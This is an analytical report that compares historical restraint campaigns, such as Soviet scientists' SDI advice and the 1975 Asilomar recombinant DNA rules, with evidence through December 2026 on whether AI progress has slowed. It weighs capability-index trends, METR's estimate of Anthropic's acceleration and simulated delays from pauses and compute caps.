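Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, used Russian archives and interviews to look for influence on the Soviet side, and found it mainly among scientists who had contacts abroad and access to their own leaders. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, in Physics Today, reports that after Reagan announced SDI, for example, a committee of Soviet scientists advised against copying it and recommended much cheaper countermeasures that could defeat an American shield. The Soviet Union did not build an equivalent system. Evangelista concludes that these international contacts were at times crucial, because they brought information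 and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate policies.

The scientists' advice probably helped because it gave Gorbachev an easy and respectable reason to do what he already had other motives for doing, including worry about the cost of a new arms race. The main rival view is that Reagan's hard line forced the Soviet Union to give way.

Gorbachev also tried slowing down alone. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site and showed that outsiders could monitor a ban from inside the country. The United States kept testing, and after about 18 months the Soviet Union resumed.

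### Biologists stop some of their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

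Several things made this halt easier to achieve than stopping an arms race. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and some of the field's leaders had signed the request, so careful researchers who paused were not letting reckless leaders pull ahead. The halt covered a short list of experiments and lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the American research, and from 1976 it could withdraw money from laboratories that broke its guidelines. The biotechnology industry also barely existed, so it had few sales to lose.

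Competition soon led some scientists to break the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene admitted using genetic material that the institutes had not yet certified, and said they had destroyed the results. While Western biologists were openly debating safety, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that tried to use genetic engineering to make biological weapons. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later called the moratorium a mistake because he thought the dangers were imaginary. The experiments proved much safer than many had feared, but nobody could be sure of that in 1974.

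### Conditions that recur in the successes

Opponents did best when a decision was still open and somebody outside the programme could stop the programme. Missile defence needed new money from Congress every year, so its critics could lose a vote in 1969 and try again in 1970. Szilard's petition had to pass through the general in charge of building the bomb, and secrecy prevented Szilard from appealing to anyone else.

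Narrow demands in which people had an obvious personal stake also attracted more support. Suburban residents who had ignored the arms race for 20 years organised within weeks against a missile base. But a government can remove the cause of the complaint and continue its weapons programme, as Nixon did by moving the bases and the nuclear powers did by testing underground. The campaign against missile defence achieved more because the scientists kept arguing against the system itself after the residents got what they wanted.

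Refusing to do the work achieved little on its own when others wanted the money, as later happened with the Pentagon's Project Maven. The biologists' halt worked because nearly everyone able to do the experiments joined it. Scientists had more influence when legislators, funders or leaders trusted them as experts. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) similarly argues that a community of American experts developed the ideas behind nuclear arms control and that other countries later adopted those ideas.

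Most of the successes also required governments to give up fairly little. Safeguard's own builders doubted it, and governments could replace atmospheric tests with underground ones. Leaders were harder to persuade when they valued a weapon more. In 1978 President Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, after a campaign against it that the Soviet Union had encouraged. But Ford notes that Carter secretly ordered the components, which the military could have assembled in 48 hours. Reagan then ordered full production, though the United States never deployed the weapon.

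## Whether the pace of AI development has changed

The figures available by early December 2026 showed AI improving faster than before, but they could not show how fast it would have improved without the pressure on AI companies. Most of that pressure was only months old. AI capability is also harder to measure than nuclear arsenals, where historians studying whether protest slowed the arms race can at least count warheads.

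### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign of a slowdown would be smaller yearly gains in the best score on capability tests after a period of steady gains, with no change in the tests to explain the difference.

Late releases would be weaker evidence, because companies seldom announce launch dates far ahead, so outsiders rarely know that a model is late. A late release also doesn't necessarily mean that research has slowed.

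A company that moved chips away from capabilities research would probably slow down before its scores showed it. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, and expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. But a single snapshot cannot show a shift, and METR has not verified the split. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check it, but that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusion.

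Such figures also depend on what a company counts as capabilities work. If it relabelled a tenth of all its computing as safety research, its reported capabilities share might fall from 64% to 54% with no change in the work itself. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work.

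All of this evidence has to be compared with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that help from AI would have doubled the frontier's speed from 14 points a year to 28, but pauses held it to 24. The scores would show a large acceleration even though the pauses had removed 4 points a year. Measuring that reduction requires knowing the 28-point rate, which nobody can observe.

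### Why a short delay is hard to see

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, or about 0.27 a week. If every developer in the world stopped for six weeks, the best score would end up only about 1.6 points below the trend.

Individual models deviate from the trend by more than that. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only about 1 point above it. Epoch also revises its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, and in November Epoch put Astra at 169.

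Suppose a typical release lands 2 points above or below the trend, and an analyst compares the average of *n* releases before a pause with the average of *n* after it. The standard error of the difference is 2√(2/*n*), so a shortfall of 1.6 points exceeds two standard errors only when *n* is at least 13. With one record-setting model every two months, the analyst would need over two years of releases on each side of the pause, and the trend would have to stay the same throughout. A long slowdown is much easier to detect. If every developer worked at half speed for a year, the best score would be 7 points below the trend, and the analyst could probably detect that from a few releases.

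Scores also lag behind decisions. OpenAI started training Astra's more powerful successor on 28 August, before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slower pace. The pretraining delay Anthropic announced on 30 November cannot have affected any score yet.

The tests can also give a false impression of a slowdown, because scores level off when models get nearly everything right, even if the models are still improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

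*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Going from 160 to 170 on an index might be a bigger improvement than going from 130 to 140, or a smaller one. A bend in the trend could therefore come partly from the scale. The objection is a good reason to distrust precise claims such as "1.9 times as fast", though it matters less when several different measures bend the same way.

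### What the scores show

Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and Epoch now gives it a score of 169. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November. If Astra came out on 3 September, the two are 67 days apart. At the earlier rate, the expected gain over that period would be 14 × 67/365, or 2.6 points, but the actual gain was 5 points.

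The exact date makes little difference. Counting from 8 September, when Astra was already on sale, gives 62 days and an expected gain of 2.4 points. The choice of score matters more, because using Astra's earlier score of 166 would give a gain of 8 points.

Two releases are weak evidence about whether the pace has changed. According to Mantell and Stewart, Astra still shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, so someone checking the index on 8 November would have seen little progress at the frontier for two months. They might have linked this to OpenAI's pause in September, but a release on 9 November more than made up for the slow period.

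The gain is slower when measured over a longer period. A version of GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Fable 5.2 came 15 months later and scored 24 points more, which is about 19 points a year. The gain from Astra to Fable 5.2 is 27 points a year. Both rates are above 14 points a year, but the one measured over the longer period is more believable.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 later in November. But higher scores do not translate directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

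Progress had begun to speed up before the summer's pauses and letters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models.

### What the companies' own curves add

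On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

The break is striking, but the data cover only 13 models, and OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase. Some of the improvement might come from training on more or better code, which would not improve a model equally at everything. The curve also could not show OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, because the pause affected only reinforcement learning.

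Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a limit based on it would need other safeguards. He also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the pace of AI development by guessing the size of training runs.

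机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2. The public index was therefore behind what Anthropic already had. The company's best model was still improving quickly two months after its chief executive asked the industry to slow down.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

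The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

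The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 matters because the whole industry sets the frontier. METR suggested that other companies might tune their models more closely to the tests, or that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its true acceleration smaller than 1.9.

The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

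METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its staff guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports another caveat: the gains might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

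In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what a doubling would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She starts from the premise that capability depends on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

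Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the current multiple of labour at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their work by about 12. The closeness of these figures is limited evidence that they are right, because people judge their own productivity poorly and a different split between labour and experiments would change Cotra's estimate a lot.

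Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

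METR's work coincided with a pause at Anthropic, which had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. But METR compared a whole year with the period before it, so a few slower weeks would barely affect the average. Its finding makes it unlikely that restraint at Anthropic outweighed the help from AI, but it does not show whether Anthropic would have gone even faster without the pause.

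### How much time a slowdown might gain

Since nobody can observe the race that would have happened otherwise, the AI Futures Project simulates it. In its model, people and AI systems use a given amount of computing power to do research, which produces better AI that speeds up further research. The modellers run the simulation with and without a limit and compare when AI reaches two milestones. At the first, AI matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. At the second, it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

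| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | Automated AI research | About 2 months |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
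| 15% cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

Lifland's figures for the pretraining delay and the waits are medians of simulated delays, and he stresses that the range is wide. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would cover every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, and that the company would keep up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration. The figure for the cap is a rough estimate from Larsen and Dean, who say they are not very confident in any single detail of their proposal. All three want a much slower pace than companies have offered, but the small estimates for modest measures don't obviously help their case, since such estimates could discourage companies from trying.

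Under a 14-day wait, researchers are always using AI that is two weeks older than the best available, so the first milestone arrives about two weeks late. The lost progress compounds, roughly doubling the delay by the second milestone.

A simple calculation also shows how getting a model six weeks late can delay research by only a few days. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late loses about 2.5 days of research at the old speed. If it would make research 50% faster, getting it equally late would delay the company by two weeks. Lifland's result therefore depends on the next pretrained model being only slightly more helpful than the existing one after further training. He thinks he has slightly underestimated the delay.

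The estimate for the cap can be checked similarly. In the published example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% leaves capabilities research with 23% of its original computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, research slows to √0.23, or 48%, of its old speed, and a milestone one year away would take about two years. This ignores growth in the company's total computing power, which would shorten the delay, and the computing power its AI researchers themselves need, which would lengthen it.

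Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", while in Lifland's model it postpones dangerous AI by less than half a week. Amodei was thinking of Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI arrives, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The six weeks could also be more valuable than the time they gain if Anthropic uses them well for security and alignment.

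Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This may be true, but a large sacrifice for the company can do very little to slow frontier AI development. The 14-day wait would probably do more, if Anthropic continues it. Even then, frontier development would slow by the full amount only if the other leading companies also waited.

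### How far each case got

The cases of pressure and restraint can be sorted by the most consequential thing they changed.

| Outcome | Cases | Part played by internal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or voluntary promise | *Pacing the Frontier*; Coxon's resignation; the White House accord; the Paris Call | Clear for the staff statement and the resignation, less so for the accords |
| Contract | Google and Project Maven; Microsoft and Unit 8200; OpenAI's wording on surveillance; Anthropic's loss of Pentagon work | Strong at Google; mixed with press reports and public criticism at Microsoft and OpenAI; a decision by company leaders at Anthropic |
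| Delay at one company | OpenAI's training pauses; Anthropic's summer pause and November delay; the government's holds on GPT-5.6 and Claude; two delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee | Formal and direct for the committee; plausible for the November delay; secondary to security incidents in most of the training pauses |
| Slower frontier | None established | – |

Several cases are hard to count as evidence that internal opposition has slowed AI development. The government's holds delayed products far more than research. DeepSeek lost time on a frontier model because officials wanted it to use Chinese chips, not out of caution. OpenAI abandoned a training run in September. Anthropic moved ahead in November, but OpenAI roughly caught up within days.

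Blocked data centres are the most likely to move into the bottom row without any agreement between companies, because they could leave several developers short of computing power at once. Any such effect would probably come after 2027 and appear in the capability scores even later.
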